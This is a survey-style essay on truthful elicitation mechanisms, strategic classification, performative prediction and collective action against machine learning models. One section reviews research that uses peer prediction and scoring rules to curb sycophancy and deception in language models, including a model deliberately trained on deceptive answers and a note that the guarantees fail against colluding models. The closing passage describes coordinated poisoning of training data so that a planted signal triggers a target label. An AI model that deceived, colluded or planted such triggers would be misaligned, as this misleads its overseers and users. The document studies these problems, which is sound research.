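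Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants as large a weight as possible. The weight falls in proportion to the loss, so experts do best by reporting truthfully under the quadratic loss and by exaggerating under the absolute loss. They prove that if the designer wants a low absolute loss, no algorithm in a broad class can bring regret per round to zero. Their best randomised method guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times that of the best expert.

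Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that reputation is relative. Doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence, so experts should care about their share of the total weight. Under that assumption, the multiplicative update can reward exaggeration even with the quadratic loss. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted experts, η is ½, and 99 of them report that an event has probability 0. The last expert believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other 99 lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the last expert keeps is about twice as large a share of the total as it would be if the event didn't happen. The expert therefore gains by reporting a probability above 0.5, which preserves more of its weight if the event happens and less if it doesn't. The best report is about 0.66, which raises the expert's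 expected share by about 1.5% compared with honesty.

### Betting a fraction of one's influence

Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in wagering mechanisms, in which people state a probability, put up a stake, and divide the pot once the outcome is known. In a design by Nicolas Lambert and co-authors, a person with stake w and loss ℓ gets back w(1 − ℓ + ℓ̄), where the stakes add up to 1 and ℓ̄ is the stake-weighted average loss. People profit if their loss is below this average, and the payments always add up to the stakes. Each person's payment falls linearly with their own loss, so if the loss is proper, reporting honestly maximizes their expected payment.

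The algorithm, called Weighted-Score Update, treats each expert's share of influence π as money and has the expert bet a fraction η of it every round. The new share is

π × (1 − η(ℓ − ℓ̄)).

Betting only a fraction of each expert's share keeps one bad forecast from eliminating a good expert. In the example with 100 experts, a unit of loss now reduces the last expert's share by 0.00495 whether or not the event happens, so the expert has no reason to favour either outcome and does best by reporting 0.5. This holds for short-sighted experts, who care only about their share in the next round. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) applies the same principle, an update linear in the loss, to learners that hear from only one expert per round.

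Requiring truthfulness barely weakens the regret guarantee. With K experts and T rounds, Freeman and colleagues set η = √(ln K / T) and prove that regret is at most 2√(T ln K). The best expert's share starts at 1/K and grows whenever that expert beats the average, but it can never exceed 1, which limits how far the learner can fall behind. Taking logarithms gives a regret of at most ln K/η + ηT, and the chosen η makes the two terms equal. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 300, or 0.03 per round. No algorithm achieves a better order of growth for general losses, even with honest experts. But with the quadratic loss, an older method called Hedge can keep regret to the order of ln K by averaging the forecasts, and Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can match it.

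They tested the algorithm on FiveThirtyEight's contest for predicting American football games. Each of the two seasons had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, but only 302 people in one season and 375 in the other forecast every game. The researchers drew ten groups of each size from these people and ran every algorithm 50 times per group. Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the multiplicative update, while Hedge had lower regret than both. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiment measures how much accuracy a learner loses by using a truthful algorithm when forecasters don't change their behaviour, but not how much it would gain by removing their reason to exaggerate.

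### Experts who look ahead

An expert who cares about influence in later rounds can sometimes gain by lying under Weighted-Score Update, though Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples. They proved that another algorithm, ELF-X, gives such experts no incentive to lie, but could not prove that its regret per round goes to zero.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) solved the problem with a related lottery in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. For each past event, their algorithm picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × loss. It follows the expert with the fewest points, and it redraws every lottery before the next round. Reporting honestly minimises an expert's chance of getting a point, and avoiding a point never hurts the expert. Since only one expert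 can get a point for each event, no expert gains by doing well specifically when rivals do badly.

The algorithm learns more slowly because it uses only one expert's loss from each event. Its regret grows like √(TN) log T for N experts, compared with √(T ln N) when experts are honest. With 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(ln N) is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that the regret of every truthful algorithm must include the factor √N, but they haven't proved it. They also assume that each expert regards the rounds as independent. Pollsters who forecast 50 states in the same election would violate this assumption, because a surprise in one state makes surprises in others more likely.

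A designer who can accept approximate honesty may not need a new algorithm. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), experts under one standard method never gain by moving their reports further than about 1/√T from their beliefs, because a learner facing many rounds uses a small step size η. In the example with 100 experts, if η is 0.01 instead of ½, the best report for the expert who believes 0.5 is about 0.502.

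### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Often the designer never learns the truth, such as whether a restaurant was noisy or an essay was well argued. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the designer as scoring each report by how well it predicts a randomly chosen peer's report.

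*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) contains a probability table that can illustrate this. Suppose two diners both find a restaurant noisy with probability 0.4 and both find it quiet with probability 0.3. Each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.15. A diner who found it noisy should expect the other to say "noisy" with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.73. A diner who found it quiet should expect the other to say "noisy" with probability 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. The platform knows these numbers, converts each report into the matching forecast, and uses the Brier score to compare that forecast with the other diner's report. Because the Brier score is proper, honesty is a best response if the other diner is honest.

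However, it is also an equilibrium for both diners to always say "noisy" without paying attention. The platform then forecasts "noisy" with probability 0.73, the other diner always says "noisy", and each loses only 0.07, compared with an average of 0.21 when both are honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names such equilibria as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the designer must know the probabilities in advance.

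Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to use several tasks so that people can't profit by always giving the same answer. Each person earns 1 if their report matches a peer's about the same restaurant and loses 1 if their reports about two different restaurants match. Honest diners agree about the same restaurant 70% of the time and about different ones 50.5% of the time, so they earn 0.195 on average. Diners who always say "noisy" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. When there are two possible answers and honest reports about the same restaurant tend to match, no pair of strategies earns more on average than honesty, and the only one that earns as much is for both people to swap the two labels.

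The repair can fail when there are more possible answers. If graders use a five-point scale, a 2 from one makes a 3 from another more likely, so they can increase their rewards by reporting both as the same grade. In 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition ruling out this strategy held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism instead rewards any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance. No strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and answering without looking at the work earns less.

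People may still coordinate on the wrong thing. If all graders judge essays by length, they will agree more than chance would predict without reading them. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which works only if somebody can establish the truth. Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people settle on uninformative equilibria. Participants did in one experiment but not in another, where having many possible answers made coordination harder.

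Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removes the need to know the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual frequency to its predicted frequency, so it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In a large group, honesty is an equilibrium.

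### Training language models with these rewards

Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing, because a wrong guess earns the same reward as admitting ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model also state its confidence and subtracts the Brier loss from the reward. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be correct always earn more on average. The logarithmic score is also proper, but under it a more accurate answer can earn less. An answer with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 20% would earn −0.30 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

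*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model on real events using only the Brier score. Both methods need outcomes or answer keys, but peer prediction can supply a reward without them.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied the Bayesian Truth Serum to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and treated each as a separate respondent. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how people would answer, and training reinforced the responses that scored well. When a user stated an opinion on the test questions, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers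 trained each version once.

The theory may not explain this success. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried two variants of the serum designed to elicit the truth from small groups, and neither reduced sycophancy. A simpler rule that gives larger rewards for rare answers did reduce it. They conjecture that the success comes from the extra reward for rarity, rather than from any guarantee that honesty is rewarded most. The guarantee is also incomplete, since a model that always gave the opposite of its belief would receive the same reward as an honest one. In one run without the reward for accurate predictions, the model collapsed into giving the same answer every time.

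Qiu, Carroll and Allen (*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, 2026) use a method called peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of quality. In a separate evaluation, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded a factor of 100. But only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment was told to deceive.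 The proofs likewise cover a model that lies alone, but not models that collude.

Several models can also check one another without further training. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had three models judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of judges, it counted the four combinations of verdicts in a two-by-two table and based the reward on the table's determinant, which is zero if either judge always gives the same verdict. After ten rounds of adjustment, the majority verdict reached 70.7% accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. Rewarding the judges can only bring out knowledge that at least one of them has. On the much harder GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

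Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked the judge whether two texts came from the same source instead of which was better. They altered summaries of Reddit posts with tricks such as changing the case of letters or inserting repeated patterns. They measured how often a pair of faithful summaries outscored a pair with one bad summary, where 50% is chance. The same-source question scored 71–76%. Asking the same model about quality scored 54–67%, even with a reference text to consult. On unaltered reviews of scientific papers, the same-source question scored only 54%.

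Robertson and Koyejo did not test a model that tries to maximise overlap, for example by packing a summary with every detail of the source, useful or not. Their guarantee covers agents that distort or discard what they know, and such a model does neither. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) adds that the judge also has influence, because it decides which answers count as the same. If the judge earns more when it finds agreement, it too has a reason to choose a definition that produces more of it.

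## Classifiers that applicants adapt to

A designer can sometimes pay people for honest answers, but a lender or college usually can't, because its applicants want to be accepted. Its main tool is the rule it uses to decide whom to accept. Researchers call the problem of choosing that rule strategic classification.

In the leader-follower game of Hardt and colleagues, the designer announces a rule, and applicants can then change their features at a cost. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, applicants whom the rule already accepts have no reason to change, and neither do those for whom getting accepted would cost more than 1. Everyone else makes the least costly change that gets them accepted, but the designer still wants to judge them by their original features.

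### A public cutoff

Suppose an admissions office scores applicants from 0 to 100. Their true scores are spread evenly over that range, and anyone with 60 or more is qualified. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 0.05 per point, perhaps by paying for test coaching that teaches nothing useful. Acceptance is worth 1 to them, so they will buy up to 20 points.

If the office sets the cutoff at 60, everyone who starts at 40 or more gets in. If it sets the cutoff at 80, only people who start at 60 or more can reach it, so the office makes no mistakes. But qualified people who start between 60 and 80 now have to buy points to get in.

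| Cutoff | Lowest true score that gets in | Unqualified people admitted, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 80 | 60 | 0% | 0.25 |

Applicants spend the same total under all three cutoffs, but at 60 the spending is by unqualified people buying places they shouldn't have, while at 80 it is by qualified people paying for places they would have had for free if nobody gamed the score.

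In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the last column the social burden, which is the average cost a qualified person must bear to be sure of acceptance. They assume that looking worse costs nothing and that larger improvements in appearance cost more, and they prove that any rule that is more accurate, once people respond, than the best rule for honest applicants also imposes a higher burden. They argue that designers should consider cutoffs between the best one for honest applicants and the most accurate one once people respond. In the example, moving from 60 to 70 removes half of the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the full burden, so an office that cares about its applicants might stop there.

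The cutoff of 80 also works only if qualified people game the score. If they refuse to, or don't realise they need to, the office rejects everyone between 60 and 80, and a fifth of its decisions are wrong again. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* raises this problem for spam filters, where the most accurate filter may require legitimate senders to doctor their emails too, so its model assumes that only spammers respond. Under that assumption, every cutoff from 60 to 80 in the example makes 20% of decisions wrong.

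### Applicants who can't all move as far

Now suppose half of the applicants pay 0.10 per point, so they can buy only 10. A cutoff of 80 still sorts the low-cost half perfectly, but high-cost applicants need a true score of 70 to reach it, so the office rejects qualified ones between 60 and 70. A cutoff of 70 sorts the high-cost half perfectly but admits low-cost applicants from 50 up. At every cutoff from 70 to 80, the mistakes add up to 5% of all applicants. Raising the cutoff within that range admits fewer unqualified low-cost applicants but rejects more qualified high-cost ones.

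Separate cutoffs of 80 and 70 would remove all the mistakes, but the office would have to know who faces which cost, and the law often forbids treating groups differently. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that whatever weight the designer gives to the two kinds of mistake, a sensible single rule wrongly admits people only from the low-cost group and wrongly rejects people only from the high-cost group, as in the example. With evenly spread scores and a constant cost per point, the cutoff doesn't affect the number of mistakes. If points cost more towards the top of the scale, the most accurate cutoff is the strictest one, and the only mistakes are rejections of qualified people from the high-cost group.

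The burden is also unequal. At a cutoff of 80, a qualified person needs to spend 0.25 on average in the low-cost half and 0.50 in the other, although some in the high-cost half will give up instead. Milli and colleagues prove that this gap widens as the cutoff rises. They show that a gap can also arise when raising a score costs everyone the same, if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a stricter cutoff would burden creditworthy Black borrowers more. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score and didn't observe how borrowers react to a stricter cutoff.

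Subsidies can hurt the applicants they are meant to help. Suppose the office has been using a cutoff of 70 and offers to pay half of the high-cost applicants' costs. Everyone can now buy 20 points, so the office raises the cutoff to 80 and stops making mistakes. A high-cost applicant with a score of 65 used to pay 0.50 for 5 points and now pays 0.75 for 15. One with a score of 70 used to get in for free and now pays 0.50. Nobody in the subsidised half gains, and many low-cost applicants pay more or lose their places. Hu and colleagues discovered this effect and proved that a subsidy can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody but the designer better off. The same subsidy would have helped if the office had already been using a cutoff of 80.

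### Learning a rule that anticipates the response

Applicants usually have many features, and the designer has only a sample of past cases. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that works when the cost of changing features is what they call separable. In the simplest version, every set of features has a score, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their scores, or zero if the new score is lower. If the rule accepts one set of features, anyone who can reach its score can get in, so the designer might as well accept every set with that score or a higher one. The designer then only needs to find a cutoff score. The method tries the cutoffs suggested by the sample and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes after applicants respond to it. With enough data, it comes as close as the designer likes to the best accuracy possible against gaming.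 That accuracy can still be low if the score is a poor guide to who is qualified.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under separable costs, at least one of any two applicants could copy the other's features at no cost. This is hard to believe when one student has better grades and the other has a better essay. But Hardt and colleagues prove that without assuming separable costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

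*Strategic Classification Made Practical*, by Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld, gives up such guarantees for a method that works with many kinds of cost and model. It replaces ordinary empirical risk minimisation with a strategic version:

minimise Σ loss(f(Δ(xᵢ)), yᵢ), where Δ(xᵢ) is person i's best response to the rule f.

During training, the algorithm calculates how each person in the sample would respond to the current rule, measures the errors on the changed features, and adjusts the rule to reduce them. But a tiny change in the rule can lead someone who would have kept their features the same to change them a lot, so the algorithm can't determine which small adjustments would help. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore calculate the responses as if acceptance rose along a smooth curve instead of switching from no to yes.

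They tested this on data about spammers from a social network, where guessing would be 50% accurate. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when users did. Training on anticipated responses brought accuracy back to about 80%. The method of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the costs were almost separable, but soon fell to 50% as they became less so. Hardt and colleagues had reported better results on the same data. In their tests, the method beat a standard classifier even when the costs it assumed were somewhat wrong.

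Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested what happens when the designer misjudges people. In one simulation, the designer thought changing features took four times as much effort as it really did, and accuracy was 74%. Training against the worst case within a range of possible effort levels raised it to 91%. A mistake about which changes were possible did more harm. In another simulation, people could change their features only along a curve, but the designer assumed they could change them in any direction. The resulting rule was 52% accurate, compared with 89% for a rule that ignored gaming. Protection against manipulation can therefore make a system less robust to errors in the designer's model of people. All these experiments simulated users with much the same formula that the method uses in training, so real users could cause larger errors.

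The same method can take applicants' interests into account. Levanon and Rosenfeld added a penalty for social burden to the training objective. On credit card data, a mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Learning while applicants keep arriving

A designer who doesn't know people's costs of changing their features can try to learn from their responses. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, the learner announces a rule in each round, sees the features one person chooses to show, and then learns that person's true label, but never sees the original features. The paper gives conditions on costs under which the learner's loss, after people respond, is still a convex function of the rule. One condition is that costs grow more than proportionally with the size of the change. The learner can then improve its rule step by step so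 that its average Stackelberg regret goes to zero. This kind of regret accounts for how people would have responded to other rules.

With a sharp cutoff, a small change in the rule can change many people's responses at once, so those conditions fail. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, study this harder case and show how ordinary regret can mislead a learner. In their example, it can choose between two rules:

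| | Error of rule A | Error of rule B |
|---|---|---|
| When people respond to A | 20% | 5% |
| When people respond to B | 90% | 25% |

Rule A is the better choice because using it gives 20% errors, while using B gives 25%. But when a learner uses A, B would have done better on the features people showed. If the learner switches to B, A would have done far worse on the features people then show. A standard no-regret learner therefore settles on B. Chen and colleagues prove that in this example, no sequence of choices can bring both kinds of regret per round to zero.

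The Grinder algorithm relies on a limit δ to how far anyone can shift their features. The features a person shows under one rule are therefore within 2δ of those they would show under any other. If every point within that distance falls on the same side of another rule's boundary, the learner knows how that rule would have classified the person without trying it. Over T rounds, Grinder's Stackelberg regret grows roughly as √T times a factor that depends on how finely people's responses divide the set of possible rules.

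### Hiding the rule

If the office in the cutoff example could keep its rule completely secret and applicants didn't try to guess it, a cutoff of 60 would produce no mistakes and burden nobody. The Nairobi experiment gives some support for secrecy, since the standard rule did worse once participants saw the formula. But Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did.

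A partial leak of the cutoff is unfair to applicants who don't learn it. Suppose half of the applicants learn the cutoff and the other half show their true scores. If the cutoff is 60, informed applicants with true scores of 40 or more get in. If the cutoff is 80, the office rejects qualified but uninformed applicants who score below 80. At any cutoff from 60 to 80, 10% of all decisions are wrong, and the mistakes favour those who know the rule. In this respect, unequal information has the same effect as unequal costs.

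Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study applicants who infer a hidden rule from the results of friends and acquaintances. If everyone in a community has the same value for some feature, its members can't discover how much that feature counts. The researchers assume that the changes applicants make can affect their true quality, and that the designer wants to maximize overall quality. They prove that the designer's rule may suit one group but lead another to make changes that lower its quality. This can't happen if the groups face similar costs. Bechavod and colleagues also cite work by Ghalme and co-authors, who found conditions under which the designer does better with a fully public rule, because secrecy makes it harder to predict and prepare for what applicants will do. Podimata notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard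 model of what applicants know.

People can also misunderstand a rule they can see. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Its user studies support the idea that people make such mistakes. Compared with perfectly rational responses, these mistakes can help or harm the designer. In the cutoff example, working on the wrong feature keeps out an unqualified applicant, but it also keeps out a qualified applicant who needed a few more points to reach 80.

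### Announcing several possible rules

A designer can also announce a set of possible rules and commit to using one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm whose coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one must also prepare for the other to be sure of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that all applicants are this cautious and change their features only if doing so would get them accepted under every announced rule.

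Adding rules to the set discourages more people from gaming. It can also discourage qualified people, so classification is usually most accurate with an amount of ambiguity between full disclosure and full secrecy. With a single score, ambiguity has little effect. If the office announces a cutoff "somewhere between 60 and 80", cautious applicants aim for 80, so the same people get in with the same effort as under a public cutoff of 80.

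Ambiguity can help more when there are several features. A linear rule on two features divides applicants with a straight line. Applicants who have to satisfy three such rules at once face a boundary with corners, which can separate the qualified from the unqualified better than any single line. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that applicants' reactions can then make the classifier more accurate than the best linear rule would be if nobody reacted.

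This depends on applicants being cautious. If the office announces the range from 60 to 80 but uses 60, a cautious applicant with a score of 55 gives up, because reaching 80 would cost 1.25. An applicant with the same score who guesses the real cutoff gains five points at a cost of 0.25 and gets in. Hikri and Rosenfeld's experiments use simulated applicants, so they don't show how many real people would take that gamble. Each added rule can also raise the cost of guaranteeing acceptance, which is one reason the paper has a regulator limit how much ambiguity the designer may use.

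### Checking what people claim

The office could also keep the cutoff at 60 and check whether scores are genuine. Suppose it detects a quarter of all faked scores, and anyone it catches loses their place and pays a fine worth another 1. Someone who is caught loses 2 in total, so the expected penalty for faking is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. That leaves at most 0.50 to spend on points, so faking is worthwhile only for people within 10 points of the cutoff. The office catches a quarter of them, so the share of applicants who are unqualified but get in falls from 20% to 7.5%. Honest qualified applicants pay nothing unless the office wrongly accuses them.

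Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyse such audits feature by feature. In their example, an applicant needs one more point. Faking a higher income costs 0.3, faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and earning a real credential costs 0.6. As before, being caught costs 2 compared with being accepted. If the firm detects 5% of fakes, the expected costs of the two lies are 0.4 and 0.3, so the applicant fakes the assets. If it detects 40%, they rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. To deter the applicant from faking assets, the firm must detect 20% of fakes, which raises the expected cost of that lie to 0.6, the same as the credential.

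A firm that can audit therefore doesn't have to ignore a feature just because applicants can fake it. This matters most when the feature is a good predictor for honest applicants. But if applicants can fake several overlapping sets of features and the firm can make only a limited number of checks, finding the best way to allocate those checks is NP-hard. The model also assumes that applicants know the chance of detection and the penalty, and that large lies are no easier to detect than small ones.

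Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing can reduce welfare. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, welfare is highest when the expected penalty is just enough to deter gaming, and any further auditing only adds false accusations. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught, so a firm can deter gaming equally well with rare checks and severe penalties or with frequent checks and mild ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare prefers frequent checks.

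## Retraining on a population that reacts

A designer who knows how people will respond to a model can allow for that when choosing it. Designers who don't know often wait until the predictions get worse, then retrain the model on new data. People react to the new model, which changes the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this process converges. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. This happens when applicants game a classifier, but it can also happen when nobody is trying to fool the model. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

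### A loop that settles and one that runs away

Suppose a video platform predicts how many hours a day visitors will spend on a video. It shows videos with higher predictions more prominently, so people watch them more. The actual time averages 10 + e × the current prediction, where e is the strength of the feedback. Each round, the platform replaces its prediction with the average it just observed.

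| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| e = 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | grows without limit |

With e = 0.5, a prediction of 20 hours leads to an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 hours of watching, so refitting leaves the prediction unchanged. With e = 1.2, each extra hour predicted adds 1.2 hours of watching, so each refit raises the prediction by more than the last.

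Feedback can also be negative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a route that becomes congested because a service predicted it would be the fastest. With e = −0.5, the predictions go 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. With e = −1, they alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

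- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters of two models differ by 1, the data they cause differ by at most ε. The difference is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model.
- **Smoothness, β.** This limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by 1.

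If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they cause differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope changes by at least γ for each unit the parameters move, so a move of βεd/γ is enough to cancel that difference. The models retrained on the two sets of data are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining shrinks the gap. In the video example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

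*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence can be slow when e is close to 1. With e = 0.99, the platform would need about 69 rounds to halve its distance from the stable prediction.

Retraining can fail if any of these assumptions doesn't hold. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcomes are 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcomes then become 0, and the next retraining changes it back. Sharp reactions like this are common in models of applicants facing a cutoff. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe a case where retraining converges if every applicant games the rule perfectly, but no stable rule exists if some fraction of them don't game it.

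### Stable models and optimal models

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which accounts for how the data change with the model. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the current model causes, with those data held fixed.

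In the video example, 20 is both stable and optimal, provided the spread of viewing times doesn't depend on the prediction. The stable and optimal predictions can differ when the prediction affects how uncertain the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a bank with two equal groups of borrowers. If the bank forecast a 50% default rate for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. Because forecasts affect interest rates, raising or lowering a group's forecast by one percentage point moves its actual default rate by 0.2 points in the same direction.

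| | Forecast for riskier group | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The safer group mirrors these figures, with forecasts of 25% and 16.7%. The optimal model's forecasts are off by almost 7 points, yet its total error is lower. Its extreme forecasts push the riskier borrowers towards default and the safer ones towards repayment, which makes both groups easier to predict. If the bank kept retraining, it would see a default rate of 76.7% in the riskier group, lower its forecast to match, and gradually return to 75%.

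Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning". Because a bank can reduce error this way, its model's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model is good for borrowers. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however people react, and can be found efficiently. He also shows that they are often undesirable. In the bank example, a forecast of a 75% default rate is accurate, but the forecast itself causes 5 percentage points of that rate.

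When applicants are strategic, the optimal model anticipates their responses, but retraining can fail to find it. Chen, Liu and Podimata give an example in which a designer chooses between two rules. Rule A is optimal, but rule B is stable because A looks far worse on the features that people show under B. A designer using B would therefore see no reason to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

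The stable and optimal models are close when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove, under similar conditions on the loss, that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data.

A sample can also mislead a designer about people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

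### Who adapts faster

The outcome also depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, a spammer does best by writing emails that get past it. If the platform retrains the filter every few hours and the spammer changes tactics once a week, the spammer should instead choose emails that will get through after the filter has adapted to them. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that the slower side in effect becomes the leader, committing to a strategy that the faster side then responds to.

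Both the learner and the agents can be better off when the agents lead. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the true outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the feature. Agents want high predictions, and each can raise the feature by up to 2 units without changing the outcome.

If the designer leads, the agents shift by 2 for any positive weight the designer chooses. The best weight is then 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, and each agent gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the agents lead with a shift of m, the designer responds with a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so each agent gains m/(1 + m²). This gain is highest at m = 1, where the weight and the gain are both 0.5. The agents choose not to shift further because the designer would respond by giving the feature less weight. The designer's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is also lower when the agents lead, falling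 from 0.4 to 0.25.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the designer's formula has no constant term, since a constant term would let the designer subtract a shift that everyone makes. The second is that the agents act as a single player. One person's data barely affect the weight, so people acting alone would each still shift by 2, and a fast designer would end up back at a weight of 0.2.

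*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the speed of adaptation. In its model, the faster institutions adapt to users, the more likely they are to end up with the outcome they like least. The paper suggests that the difference may arise because it models a population of institutions instead of a single designer.

### Groups that coordinate their data

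People can gain more influence over a model by acting together. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off at the same time, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logged back on.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a group must be to influence a model by coordinating changes to its training data. A share α of the people who supply the data follow a common plan, and the rest behave as usual. The group wants the model to link a signal, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, to a target label, such as "web developer". Members add the signal to their data and change their label to the target. The group's success S(α) is the probability that the model assigns the target label to a new case when the signal is added.

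If the signal appears in a share ξ of ordinary data, and the model is the most accurate one for the combined data, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

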